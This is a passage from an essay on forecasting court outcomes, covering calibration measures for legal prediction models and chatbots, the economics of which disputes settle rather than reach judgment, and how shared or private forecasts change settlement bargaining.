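ECE is also not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster could reduce it to zero by stating the base rate of 60% for all ten claims.

A reliability diagram shows the gaps that ECE averages. The horizontal axis gives the average forecast in each bin and the vertical axis gives the share that came true, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the forecasts were too high. In the example, the 90% group lies below the line, the 20% group just above it and the 60% group far above it. The 60% group's large gap is weak evidence of miscalibration because the group contains only two claims, and if each had a 60% chance of winning, both would win 36% of the time. A good diagram therefore also shows how many forecasts each point represents.

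### One Supreme Court term

Stiglitz appears to have been the first to publish calibration figures for a model of the Supreme Court. For the 501 individual votes in the 2024 term, the model had a Brier score of 0.17 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058 in ten equal-width bins. The points on the reliability diagram are close to the diagonal, with roughly random deviations. Stiglitz considers the model well calibrated and cites earlier research in which recalibrated models had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.09 on text-based tasks.

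Stiglitz compares the model's Brier score of 0.17 with the 0.35 that a forecaster would get by predicting with certainty that every vote would be to reverse. The model's score is about half as large, but the baseline is weak, because nobody who knew that about a third of votes go the other way would be certain. A fairer baseline is to forecast the base rate every time. Since 328 of the 501 votes were to reverse, that means giving each vote a 65% chance of reversal, which scores 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. The model's score is about a quarter lower.

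The model's Brier score for whole cases was 0.16, slightly better than its score for votes. Stiglitz takes this as a sign of a somewhat closer match between forecasts and outcomes. But case outcomes were also easier to forecast, because the Court reversed in 41 of 56 cases. Forecasting a 73% chance of reversal in every case would have scored 0.20. The model improved on that baseline by about 18%, less than its improvement over the baseline for votes.

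Stiglitz's simulation uses forecasts of individual votes to forecast case outcomes, so it has to account for justices voting together. If nine justices each had a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the Court would reverse 73% of the time if they decided independently, but only 60% of the time if they always voted the same way. A simulation that treated the votes as independent would therefore be overconfident about cases even if every vote forecast were perfectly calibrated. To avoid this, Stiglitz adds a shared random influence to the votes in each case and sets its strength from validation data.

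### How much of the error is chance?

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will almost always have an ECE above zero. Take a bin of n forecasts that all state a probability p, and suppose p is exactly right. The share that comes true will still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The average distance from the expected share is about 0.8 times that, so the typical gap in the bin is

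0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 50 votes forecast at 65%, chance alone produces an average gap of about five percentage points between the forecast and the observed rate. If 501 independent votes were spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04 by chance. Stiglitz reports 0.058, which is not far above that, but is also close to the 0.06 or so expected from a model whose probabilities are all wrong by five points. One term of votes is too little data to distinguish these two models reliably.

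The votes aren't independent, which makes the noise larger. The model can get several justices' votes wrong at once in a surprising case. At the extreme, if all the votes in each case moved together, 501 votes would carry no more information than 56 cases, and chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.13 in ten bins. The ECE from chance alone must therefore lie between 0.04 and 0.13, and 0.058 is near the bottom of that range.

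For whole cases, Stiglitz uses three bins, because ten would leave too few cases in each, and reports an ECE of 0.09. With 56 cases in three bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. The results therefore give no sign of serious miscalibration, but errors of five or ten percentage points could easily go undetected in a sample this small, and they are large enough to change whether a client should accept an offer.

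Brier scores are noisy too. Lu scored the forecasts of a dozen language models on several hundred general questions, with standard errors mostly around 0.01. With only 56 questions, the standard errors would be between 0.02 and 0.03, so a case-level improvement of 0.04 over the base rate is at most suggestive. Lu also cites a calculation that a noticeably noisier forecaster would beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

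### Declining to forecast

In selective prediction, a system makes a forecast only when its confidence is above some threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it forecasts, and risk is its error rate on those cases. If the system in Lera and colleagues' study made forecasts only when it put the probability of a win or a loss above 90%, its coverage would be about 5% and its risk between 3% and 5%. Those error rates also fit the stated probabilities, since forecasts between 90% and 100% should be wrong less than 10% of the time.

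*The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested which design choices make a model's confidence useful for this, using about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints by individuals against states. Larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident. Monte Carlo dropout gave the best confidence estimates. It runs the model many times with random parts of its network switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Stiglitz's model averages repeated runs of this kind to get its probabilities.

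Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that they took the case facts from the judgments themselves, so the models' confidence may look more useful than it would be to a lawyer with a pending case.

### Language models on legal questions

The specialised models above calculate probabilities directly. When a lawyer asks a chatbot how sure it is, the chatbot instead writes a number as part of its answer, and a high number does not always mean the answer is reliable.

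*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested recent models on 5,314 questions about American case law. Each question quotes a court citing an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes what that case decided. Demir removed the right answer from 1,670 of the questions, so the correct response was "none of these". The six text-generating models still chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those questions. They gave no probabilities in this test, so the results show how readily they guess but don't measure their calibration.

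Other models in the test, called "decision models", return a probability for each option and write no text. One of them, Jev, had an ECE of 0.056, but Demir cites evidence that decision models often overstate the probability of their most likely answer and that their calibration shifts with the wording of the question. Qwen3-8B, a language model small enough for a law firm to run on its own hardware, had an ECE of 0.504. After Demir trained it on 10,000 similar questions with their correct answers, its ECE fell to 0.023, so language models don't have to be poorly calibrated.

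*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in a legal conclusion from 1 to 10. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. These figures count confidently wrong answers and, as the study acknowledges, are not a formal measure of calibration. A chatbot that never rated its confidence above 8 would get zero, the best possible score, however often it was wrong.

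Wording also affects models' answers about legal interpretation. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models how ordinary English speakers would understand a legal text applied to the facts of a dispute. Subtle changes to the prompt altered the answers, and even the best-calibrated models were weak predictors of what people thought. If a lawyer gets 70% from one phrasing and 45% from another, there is no obvious way to choose between them. A calibration test that uses a single phrasing would not reveal this inconsistency.

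None of these tests involves forecasting a decision that a court has yet to make. General models have done well at identifying the winners of Supreme Court cases, but Stiglitz notes it is unclear how their calibration compares with the specialised model's.

### Lawyers

The alternative to a machine's probability is usually a lawyer's estimate. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' survey, described earlier, is direct evidence that lawyers are often poorly calibrated, but its results aren't comparable with an ECE for forecasts of Supreme Court decisions. The lawyers estimated their chances of reaching goals they had set themselves, so a lawyer could look better calibrated by setting easier goals. Lawyers also risk losing clients if they sound doubtful, a pressure that doesn't affect a researcher's model.

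Lera and colleagues also cite *Let's Not Make a Deal* (2008), in which Kiser, Asher and McShane found that parties who reject settlement offers frequently do worse at trial. That finding alone doesn't prove overconfidence. A bakery owner who correctly puts her chance of winning at 60% can reasonably turn down the insurer's $40,000, as in the earlier example, but will still do worse than the offer 40% of the time. To show that she was overconfident, a researcher would need to know what chance of winning she gave herself when she refused.

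An imperfectly calibrated forecasting tool can still improve on an overconfident lawyer. But to show that it does, researchers would have to collect probabilities from both for the same pending cases and score them the same way.

### Recalibration

If a model's 90% forecasts come true only 75% of the time, recalibration replaces 90% with 75%. It makes such corrections across the range of forecasts, using decided cases that the model did not learn from. Most methods work on the log-odds of the forecast probability p, s = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%.

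Platt scaling replaces the forecast with 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)) and picks the values of a and b that best fit the decided cases. A value of a below 1 pulls the forecasts towards the middle, and b moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, divides s by a single number, the temperature, so it can make a model more or less confident but can't correct a general lean towards one side. Neither method can improve the model's ranking of the cases, as long as a is positive.

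In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) applied temperature scaling to a model that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of each right that an applicant relied on. Scaling reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.238 to 0.030, close to the 0.025 that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance with 1,575 test items in ten bins. The correction was large. One of the temperatures was 5.5, which turns a 99% forecast into 70% and a 90% forecast into 60%.

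The model did worse on the 112 items that had divided the judges, with an ECE of 0.299 before scaling and 0.080 afterwards. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.07 to 0.09 on so few items, depending on how they spread over the bins, so the error after scaling doesn't show that recalibration failed on these hard cases. The higher error before scaling is much harder to attribute to chance.

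Xu and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities with the share of judges who voted each way, and the match was poor. Scaling made it worse overall, because the judges were unanimous on most items and the scaled model was seldom close to certain. This comparison is a different test from calibration. If six of seven judges vote for the applicant, that doesn't mean she had an 86% chance of winning, since she might have won by the same majority every time. An applicant deciding whether to bring a case mainly needs to know her chance of winning, rather than the likely split.

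### When the mix of cases changes

Recalibration averages over past cases, so it depends on new cases being similar. Suppose a tool gives an 80% chance to two kinds of claim. Claimants with good documents win 90% of the time, while those who rely on a single witness win 50%. If the decided cases contain equal numbers of each, 70% of claimants win, and recalibration correctly lowers the forecast to 70%. Then insurers start settling most of the documented claims, until three-quarters of those that reach judgment depend on a witness. The win rate falls to 60%, so the recalibrated forecast is ten points too high, even though judges treat each kind of claim as before.

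The base rate can also differ between courts that apply the same law. In French appeals over where children live after their parents separate, the data in *The Judge Variable* show that the mother was awarded residence in 74% of rulings in Montpellier but only 60.5% in Agen. A standard correction is to multiply the odds in each forecast by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For a move from Montpellier to Agen the ratio is about 0.54, so a 90% forecast becomes 83%. But this assumes that the cases mothers win look the same in both places, and that the cases they lose do too. That assumption is doubtful, because the same study found that patterns learned from one judge's rulings did not carry over to other judges.

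Forecasts of how much a court will award can have the same problem. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, tested a range of methods, including GPT-5.4, on damages for suffering and similar harms at the European Court of Human Rights. The most accurate was a conventional statistical model. Its average error was 17% lower than that of always predicting the typical past award on cases resembling those it had learned from, but only 7% lower on less familiar cases. All the methods were poor at predicting very high awards, which a defendant would most want to foresee.

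Developers can repeat the recalibration as new judgments arrive, but they need many of them. For forecasts near 50%, the standard error of the observed win rate falls to five percentage points only after about 100 decided cases. The Supreme Court takes nearly two terms to decide that many cases across all areas of law.

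## Why are decided cases not a fair sample of disputes?

The selection effect depends on which disputes the parties leave for the courts to decide, and economists have tried to identify them for forty years. One answer is that they are the close ones. But if defendants know things that claimants don't, courts may mostly decide weak claims instead, and nobody can tell which has happened from a record of judgments alone.

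### The settlement range

Suppose the bakery's owner thinks she has a 75% chance of winning $100,000, the contractor's insurer thinks she has a 40% chance, and each side would have to spend another $15,000 to reach a judgment. The owner expects to net $60,000 from going to judgment ($75,000 minus her costs), so she won't settle for less. The insurer expects a judgment to cost it $55,000 ($40,000 plus its costs), so it won't pay more than that to settle. No settlement is acceptable to both, so they litigate.

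If the owner put her chance at 60%, she would accept $45,000, and any payment between $45,000 and $55,000 would leave both sides better off by their own estimates. These sums are the settlement range. To state the condition in general, let Pc and Pd be the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the claimant's chance, J the sum at stake, and C the costs that the two sides would save between them by settling. There is no settlement range when

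(Pc − Pd) × J > C.

If the parties' estimates are 75% and 40%, the left side is $35,000 and the right side is $30,000, so they litigate. If the estimates are 60% and 40%, the left side falls to $20,000, so they settle.

This condition doesn't depend on the strength of the claim. If both sides put the owner's chance of winning at 80%, the settlement range runs from $65,000 to $95,000. If both put it at 20%, the range runs from $5,000 to $35,000. Both ranges are $30,000 wide, so a weak claim can settle as easily as a strong one, but for less money.

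The condition assumes that the parties care only about average results and that they settle whenever there is a range of settlements both would accept. Klerman and Lee question the second assumption in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). Two sides can agree that a deal is possible and still go to court because neither will give way on the amount.

### Why close cases reach court

The best-known account of which disputes produce large disagreements comes from Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Their model has four steps:

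1. Every dispute has a position on a line, which measures how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires. The legal standard is a point on the line. The claimant wins every dispute beyond that point and loses the others.
2. Both parties know the standard, but each estimates the position of their dispute with some random error.
3. Each party turns its estimate into a probability that the claimant will win, allowing for the error.
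4. The parties go to judgment if their probabilities are far enough apart to leave no settlement range.

*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) illustrates the idea with a traffic accident. The driver is liable if she exceeded the limit of 30 miles per hour, and each side's estimate of her speed can be off by 5. If she was doing 50, one side might think 45 and the other 55, but they agree that she was speeding, so they settle. If she was doing 30, the same size of error might lead the driver to think 25 and the plaintiff 35, so each side expects to win.

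The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose the bakery owner's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard, so she gives herself a 50% chance. The insurer's estimate is one standard deviation (a typical error) less favourable to her, so it gives her a 16% chance. On a $100,000 claim, the 34-point gap is worth $34,000, which is more than the $30,000 in joint costs, so they litigate. If both estimates were two standard deviations worse for the owner, she would put her chance at about 2% and the insurer would put it at 0.1%. The gap would be worth only about $2,000, so they would settle.

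The famous prediction that claimants win 50% of decided cases follows from this. Suppose that in 60 disputed accidents the driver was going up to 5 miles per hour below the speed limit, that in 40 she was going up to 5 above it, and that the number of accidents falls steadily as speed rises. If the parties litigate all 100, claimants win 40%. Better evidence then lets them settle every case except those within 1 mile per hour of the limit. About 10.4 of the remaining cases are below it and 9.6 above, so claimants win 48%. As the errors shrink further, the parties litigate only cases even closer to the standard, and the share that claimants win approaches 50%. The result doesn't depend on where the law sets the standard, or on how many strong and weak claims there were to begin with.

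Priest and Klein used graphs and simulations to argue that the win rate approaches 50% as the parties' estimates become perfectly accurate. Lee and Klerman (2016) first proved this, in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, for disputes in which both sides have the same amount at stake. They also found that when the parties make larger errors, settlement only sometimes brings the win rate closer to 50% than it would be if courts decided every dispute, contrary to a broader reading of the theory in which it always does.

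If parties could predict judgments almost perfectly, nearly all of them would settle, but real litigation seems to be far from that limit. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds, and say that in other countries it is often 20% or lower. Priest and Klein thought that about 99% of American cases settled, because only 1% went to trial, but many cases end with neither a trial nor a settlement.

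### Private information

In Priest and Klein's model, both sides are equally well informed but make different mistakes. Bebchuk's *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (1984) showed that settlement can also fail because one side knows more than the other.

In a version of the dispute without the insurer, the contractor knows whether its electrician tested the oven's wiring, but the owner doesn't. Half of the contractors in such disputes were careless and would lose in court 80% of the time. The other half were careful and would lose 30% of the time. The owner makes a single demand, which the contractor can accept or refuse.

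A careless contractor expects going to court to cost it $95,000, including its own legal costs, and a careful one expects $45,000. If the owner demands $45,000 to settle, both kinds pay. If she demands $95,000, only the careless kind pays, and she takes the careful kind to court, where she expects to receive $15,000 after costs. The higher demand brings her $55,000 on average, so she makes it. Courts therefore decide only the disputes with careful contractors. Claimants win 30% of these cases, but would win 55% if courts decided every dispute.

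This version of the model, with two kinds of defendant, comes from *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell 1996). Different starting numbers can produce any win rate in decided cases. Shavell also showed that, whatever that rate is, the settled claims could have had any other rate if courts had decided them. For example, if careless contractors would lose 70% of the time instead of 80%, the owner would demand $85,000, the same disputes would settle, and claimants would still win 30% of decided cases.

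In this model, one-sided cases can reach court, because a contractor that is almost certain to win has the best reason to refuse a high demand. If claimants have the private information instead, the strongest claims go to court.

In most disputes each side knows something the other doesn't. Klerman and colleagues give the example of a dismissed worker who knows how her supervisor treated her, while the employer knows how her work compared with her coworkers'. When they modelled such disputes, close cases were again the most likely to reach court, but the win rate depended on how the parties bargained. If one side could make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, it settled nearly all the cases it would probably have lost and won more than half of the rest.

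Accurate estimates don't guarantee a 50% plaintiff win rate either. *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (Gelbach, 2013) proved that any win rate is possible even if both sides are equally well informed and their estimates are almost perfect. The 50% result depends on more specific assumptions about how the two sides' beliefs are distributed.

### Unequal stakes

Priest and Klein limited the 50% prediction to disputes in which the defendant stands to lose what the claimant stands to win. Suppose a judgment for the bakery would also cost the contractor $30,000 in lost business. If the contractor puts the owner's chance at 40%, as the insurer did at the start, it will pay up to $67,000 to settle (40% of $130,000, plus $15,000 in costs). That is more than the $60,000 she wants, so the two sides settle a dispute that went to judgment in the earlier example. If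 the contractor puts her chance at 20%, it will pay up to $41,000, and they still litigate.

The extra $30,000 matters most in the cases the contractor is most afraid of losing. Defendants with more to lose therefore settle more of the strong claims, and claimants win fewer than half of the cases left. If claimants have more at stake, for instance because they want a ruling they can use in later disputes, they win more than half.

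### What forty years of tests support

Testing these theories properly requires information about the merits of settled disputes, which researchers rarely have. Klerman and Lee think the best test may be a study of medical malpractice by Studdert and Mello (2007). Experts read the files of both settled and litigated claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Doctors and their insurers tended to settle when there had been an error, so only 10% of those claims went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims without one.

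Another test comes from the thirteenth century, when people could bring private criminal prosecutions and settle them. For a time, judges stopped honouring the settlements and asked juries for verdicts anyway, so historians have verdicts in settled cases, which almost never exist. The rate of guilty verdicts in one group, settled or litigated, was more than twice the rate in the other.

One exception is *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), in which Helland, Klerman and Lee used reports that New York lawyers file when a case closes, which record both settlements and awards. The average settlement was very close to the average judgment, counting cases the plaintiff lost as zero, and the amounts had a similar spread. This could mean there was little or no selection in these cases. But the study also found that more general versions of the standard models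 could explain the same figures, so it doesn't rule selection out.

Klerman and Lee conclude that the evidence supports selection in general but only weakly supports the 50% prediction. Nearly all studies of tried cases find a win rate other than 50%. That doesn't refute the theory, because the stakes may have been unequal or the parties' estimates inaccurate. A better test is whether win rates get closer to 50% where trials are rarer, and Waldfogel (1995) found that they do. Claimants won close to half the trials in groups of cases where only about 10% went to trial, but win rates varied widely where trials were common.

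Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, found a similar pattern in about half a million observations from Taiwan, where fewer than 25% of cases settle. They call their evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence matters because the theory was designed with American courts in mind, and Taiwan has far fewer lawyers and no broad exchange of documents before trial. Even so, a forecaster can't assume a 50% win rate in any particular court, because the tendency toward that rate appears where trials are rare.

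The evidence on unequal stakes is weaker. Kessler and colleagues (1996) found that claimants' win rate was 3.8 percentage points lower when defendants had more at stake, but the result was only borderline significant. Malpractice claimants win few trials, as the theory predicts, since doctors have reputations to protect. But the private information theory predicts the same thing, because doctors probably know more than their patients about what went wrong.

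Priest and Klein also believed that selection was strong enough to make win rates useless as evidence about the law or the quality of claims. Siegelman and Donohue's (1995) study of employment discrimination cases suggests otherwise. They expected more weak claims in recessions, when dismissed workers struggle to find new jobs and have more reason to sue. If settlement had filtered out the extra weak claims, the win rate would have stayed the same, but it fell. Klerman and Lee take this as a sign that researchers can learn something from win rates. Gelbach is more sceptical, because a change in the win rate reveals a change in the law only under conditions that are hard to check.

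### Forecasts instead of win rates

A 50% win rate doesn't prove that the cases were close, so Stiglitz looked at the forecasts his Supreme Court model made for the 2024 term. If parties settle the lopsided disputes, few forecasts should be near 0% or 100%.

The average forecast was a 65% chance of reversal. The forecasts fit a bell curve that puts about two-thirds of cases between 50% and 80%, and the party seeking reversal was sure to lose in hardly any of them. Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein, after allowing for how the Court chooses its cases.

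That allowance makes the result hard to interpret. The justices prefer cases they suspect were wrongly decided, and this second round of selection could explain why the forecasts centre on 65% and not 50%. But the justices would presumably turn away hopeless appeals even if the parties had settled their disputes at random. We would therefore expect few hopeless appeals from the Court's choices alone, so their scarcity is weak evidence about how the parties choose which disputes to settle.

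A model can also give mid-range forecasts because it has little information, and Stiglitz's model seems to stay close to the base rate when that happens. It was right in every case where its confidence was at least 75%, so some of these cases may have been more one-sided than its forecasts implied. It also made its forecasts after oral argument, using information the parties didn't have when they were deciding whether to settle.

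The average chance of reversal ranged from 54% in criminal procedure cases to 69% in economic cases. Stiglitz suggests unequal stakes as a reason, since someone facing prison will pursue an appeal that a company would drop. But the differences between areas of law rest on very few cases, including only ten on criminal procedure.

Stiglitz also proposes a stronger test. A model would use only information available in all appeals to forecast both the cases that reached the Supreme Court and those that ended one level below. Comparing the two sets of forecasts would show directly whether the cases that went further were more evenly balanced.

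### Settlement and uncertainty in ordinary lawsuits

The civil lawsuits that Lera and colleagues studied avoid some of these problems because trial courts don't pick their cases and the data include settlements. The researchers compared settlement rates with the entropy of the model's forecasts, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over a win, a loss and a settlement.

Settlement was most common when forecasts were neither very certain nor very uncertain. About a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to moderate uncertainty, then fell to about a third for the least certain forecasts.

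The fall in the settlement rate when the outcome is uncertain fits Priest and Klein's theory, since the parties are then more likely to disagree about who will win. The low rate when the outcome is nearly certain doesn't fit, because parties who can both see who will win should have little to argue about. Lera and colleagues suggest that many of these cases never become real contests. A defendant who is sure to lose may not respond at all, and a judge may quickly dismiss a hopeless claim. Such cases fall outside bargaining theories, which assume that both sides are prepared to fight.

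But Lera and colleagues warn that part of the pattern follows from how they measured uncertainty. Entropy is highest when the model gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. If such forecasts are calibrated, about a third of those cases will settle, which matches the data. The model's near-certain forecasts are mostly of wins and losses, so few of those cases will settle. Some rise and fall in the settlement rate would therefore appear even if the parties ignored uncertainty.

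Entropy also doesn't measure how evenly matched the parties are. A forecast of 60% settlement, 30% loss and 10% win has the same entropy as one of 60% loss, 30% settlement and 10% win, but settlement is twice as likely in the first. Lera and colleagues suggest measuring only the uncertainty between a win and a loss, which would remove the problem. Until someone does that, the paper's results are weak evidence about why parties settle.

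Lera and colleagues' finding on how long cases last is more persuasive. The longer cases were harder to predict from the beginning, and the easier ones ended sooner. Average entropy therefore rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest, out of a maximum of 1.10. When they compared cases of the same final length, entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout.

Selection therefore happens throughout a case, not only just before trial. Each settlement, default or early dismissal makes the remaining group a little harder to forecast. If the bakery's case is still going after two years, its outcome was probably already uncertain when the owner filed it, and the evidence hasn't necessarily become more confusing since.

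Selection can change which areas of law look predictable. Lera and colleagues found that tort claims were the easiest to forecast, but Waldfogel had inferred that tort outcomes were more uncertain than contract or property outcomes. Both could be right, because Waldfogel estimated the parties' uncertainty in cases that reached trial, while Lera and colleagues included cases that ended much earlier.

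### The missing verdicts

A model can be perfectly calibrated on decided cases and still be wrong about the disputes that settle. In the example where the contractor knows whether its electrician tested the wiring, claimants win 30% of the cases that reach judgment. A model trained on those judgments will forecast 30%, and each new batch of judgments will match the forecast. But an owner who has just sent her demand letter doesn't know whether the electrician tested the wiring. Her chance of winning is 55%, so a forecast of 30% could lead her to settle for far too little.

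More judgments wouldn't correct this error, because they would all come from disputes with careful contractors. Recalibration wouldn't help either, since it uses the same judgments. A more detailed file might help, but only if it contained the fact that separates the two groups. At the start of a dispute, only the contractor knows that fact. The error would change if forecasts began to influence which disputes settle.

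The most common statistical method for correcting a sample like this needs data on settled cases as well as decided ones. Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, note that researchers rarely have both. Medical malpractice is an exception because insurers keep records of what they pay. Hylton and Kim propose a method that uses only appeal decisions. It assumes that parties litigate because both are too optimistic, and it estimates which disputes would have settled partly from the number of lawyers and the length of the court's opinion. The correction depends on those assumptions, so if cases fail to settle because one side knows something the other doesn't, the method corrects for the wrong kind of selection.

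Settlement payments, where they are known, cannot replace verdicts. Suppose the bakery settles for $50,000, and both sides agreed on its chance of winning. With costs of $15,000 each, the owner would accept that sum if the chance was 65% or lower, and the insurer would pay it if the chance was 35% or higher, so the payment is consistent with any chance from 35% to 65%.

Of the 100 disputes described at the start, 70 settled, and claimants won 12 of the 30 that courts decided. The win rate across all 100 would have been 12% if every settled claim had failed in court, and 82% if every one had succeeded. The court records can't narrow that range without some assumption about why the parties settled.

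## What happens to settlement when the parties see a forecast?

A forecast that both sides see and partly believe should produce more settlements, because it brings their estimates closer together. A forecast that only one side sees can have the opposite effect. The best field evidence comes from Mexico City's labour court, where personalised predictions from neutral researchers led more dismissed workers to settle on the day they saw them. The predictions made little difference when only the lawyers were present. Lawyers say that cases are harder to settle when clients consult chatbots, but that is only their impression.

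### A forecast both sides see

In the earlier example, the bakery's owner put her chance of winning $100,000 at 75%, and the contractor's insurer put it at 40%. Their estimates of the expected award therefore differed by $35,000, more than the $30,000 in costs that a settlement would have saved them, so the dispute went to judgment.

Now suppose a tool gives the owner a 55% chance, both sides see the forecast, and each moves halfway towards it. The owner's estimate falls to 65% and the insurer's rises to 47.5%. The gap narrows to 17.5 points, or $17,500, so the two sides now have room to settle. The owner will accept $50,000 or more, and the insurer will pay up to $62,500.

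The two sides don't have to trust the forecast this much. If each moves a share w of the way towards it, the gap between their estimates Pc and Pd shrinks to

(1 − w)(Pc − Pd).

In this dispute, moving slightly more than one-seventh of the way is enough to bring the gap below 30 points.

The size of the new gap doesn't depend on what the forecast is. A forecast of 20% would also halve the original gap, but the parties would then settle for between $32,500 and $45,000. If both sides trust a forecast equally, an inaccurate one can lead to as many settlements as an accurate one, but for the wrong amounts. So a higher settlement rate is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

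Lower legal costs can cancel the benefit. *AI and the law (2024)* applies the standard settlement formula to generative AI and predicts that the technology will influence settlement mainly through its effect on litigation, since settlement agreements are already simple documents. If AI tools cut each side's cost of reaching a judgment from $15,000 to $8,000, settling would save the two sides only $16,000 in total, and even the 17.5-point gap would be too wide for them to settle.

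Lera and colleagues suggest that calibrated forecasts could make litigation more efficient, but they expect forecasts to help least in the uncertain disputes where the parties most need them.

### A forecast only one side sees

Suppose instead that the owner starts at 60% and the insurer at 40%, so they could settle for between $45,000 and $55,000. Then only the owner sees a flattering forecast of 85%, and she moves halfway to it, to 72.5%. The gap is now 32.5 points. She wants at least $57,500 and the insurer still won't pay more than $55,000, so they litigate.

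If the insurer had also seen the 85% forecast and moved halfway toward it, its estimate would have risen to 62.5%. The two sides could then have settled for between $57,500 and $77,500. A settlement in that range might have been more than the claim was worth, but both sides would have avoided the cost of a judgment.

A private forecast can also help the parties settle. If the owner starts at 75%, privately sees a forecast of 55%, and moves halfway towards it, her estimate falls to 65%. That is 25 points above the insurer's 40%, and they can settle for between $50,000 and $55,000. The effect depends on whether the forecast moves her towards the insurer's estimate or away from it.

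More settlement isn't always good for both sides, though. Suppose the owner thinks her chance of winning is 40%, so she would accept anything above $25,000. The insurer has a reliable tool that puts her chance at 70%. The insurer would pay up to $85,000 to avoid a judgment, but it offers $30,000 and she accepts. Going to judgment would have been worth $55,000 to her on average.

Lera and colleagues note that parties who litigate often ("repeat players") are best placed to use forecasting tools. In many routine cases in American state courts, a company that files many lawsuits is suing a person who has no lawyer. If forecasts are most accurate in routine cases, they may add to the advantage these companies already have.

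### Who would pay for a forecast?

A party that buys a forecast can choose whether to show it to the other side. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) models this choice. In the model, the forecast is always right, the buyer can prove what the forecast was, and each side knows whether the other has bought one.

Suppose the bakery's owner buys the forecast. If it predicts a win, she shows it to the insurer, and they settle for $100,000. If it predicts a loss, she keeps quiet. But the insurer knows that she has a forecast and would have disclosed good news, so it treats her silence as bad news and offers nothing. She then drops the claim, because pursuing it would cost her $15,000 and she would lose. Both sides end up knowing who would win, whether or not she discloses the forecast. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the insurer buys it.

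When the two sides already agree on the owner's chances, they have no reason to pay for the forecast. If both put her chance at 60% and they bargain on equal terms, they settle for $60,000. With the forecast, she would have a 60% chance of getting $100,000 and a 40% chance of getting nothing, which also averages $60,000. Gans assumes that neither side minds risk, so neither gains from the forecast.

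If the parties' costs differ, one side would gain from a forecast, but neither buys it. Suppose reaching a judgment would cost the insurer $25,000 and the owner $15,000. The insurer has more to save by settling, so it pays $65,000. With a forecast, its average payment would be $63,000, because the claim would end without payment if the forecast predicted that the owner would lose. The insurer would gain $2,000 and the owner would lose the same amount, so buying the forecast would only reduce their combined money by its price. They do better to settle first and share that saving. If the forecast costs $1,000, Gans's formula gives a settlement of $63,500. The owner gets $1,500 less than if no forecast had been for sale, even though nobody bought it.

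The result changes when the parties disagree. Suppose the owner puts the chance of winning at 75%, the insurer puts it at 40%, and going to judgment would cost each side $15,000. The owner expects to get $75,000 on average with a forecast and $60,000 by going to judgment. The insurer expects to pay $40,000 with a forecast and $55,000 without one. Each would therefore pay up to $15,000 for a forecast. They can't settle without buying one, because each expects the forecast to support its own estimate, and only an actual forecast can end the disagreement.

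Each party would also prefer the other to pay for the forecast. Gans avoids this difficulty by assuming that the parties' costs differ enough for the seller to set a price that only one of them will accept.

Parties who would settle without a forecast may still want one. Suppose the owner puts her chance of winning at 60%, the insurer puts it at 40%, and they would settle for $50,000 without a forecast. With one, she expects to get $60,000 and the insurer expects to pay $40,000, so each thinks the forecast is worth $10,000, but they can't both be right. Since they would have settled anyway, the forecast only moves money from one to the other, and the buyer has to pay for it.

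### Imperfect forecasts and ambiguous silence

Real forecasting tools are sometimes wrong. Gans argues that an imperfect forecast would not change the main qualitative results, but acknowledges that demand would be lower and that each side would no longer be sure what the other believes.

The parties can also fail to settle after seeing an imperfect forecast. If the owner starts at 90% and the insurer at 20%, and each moves halfway towards the forecast, they are still 35 points apart. They litigate, and one of them has also paid for the forecast.

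The model's other fragile assumption is that each side knows whether the other has a forecast. Gans suggests that sellers would offer subscriptions, as legal technology firms already do, because selling forecasts case by case is difficult. But an insurer may not know whether a lawyer with a subscription has used it on a particular claim.

Suppose both sides start by giving the owner a 60% chance of winning, and the insurer thinks there is an even chance that the owner's lawyer has run a perfect forecast. In 100 such disputes, 50 lawyers have no forecast, 30 learn that the owner will win and disclose it, and 20 learn that she will lose and say nothing. The insurer hears nothing in 70 disputes, and the owner would win 30 of them, all from the group without a forecast. Silence therefore lowers the insurer's estimate from 60% to 43%. Because the insurer can't tell why a lawyer is silent, an owner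 whose lawyer has seen a losing forecast can still get a payment, and an owner whose lawyer never ran one is offered less than her claim is worth.

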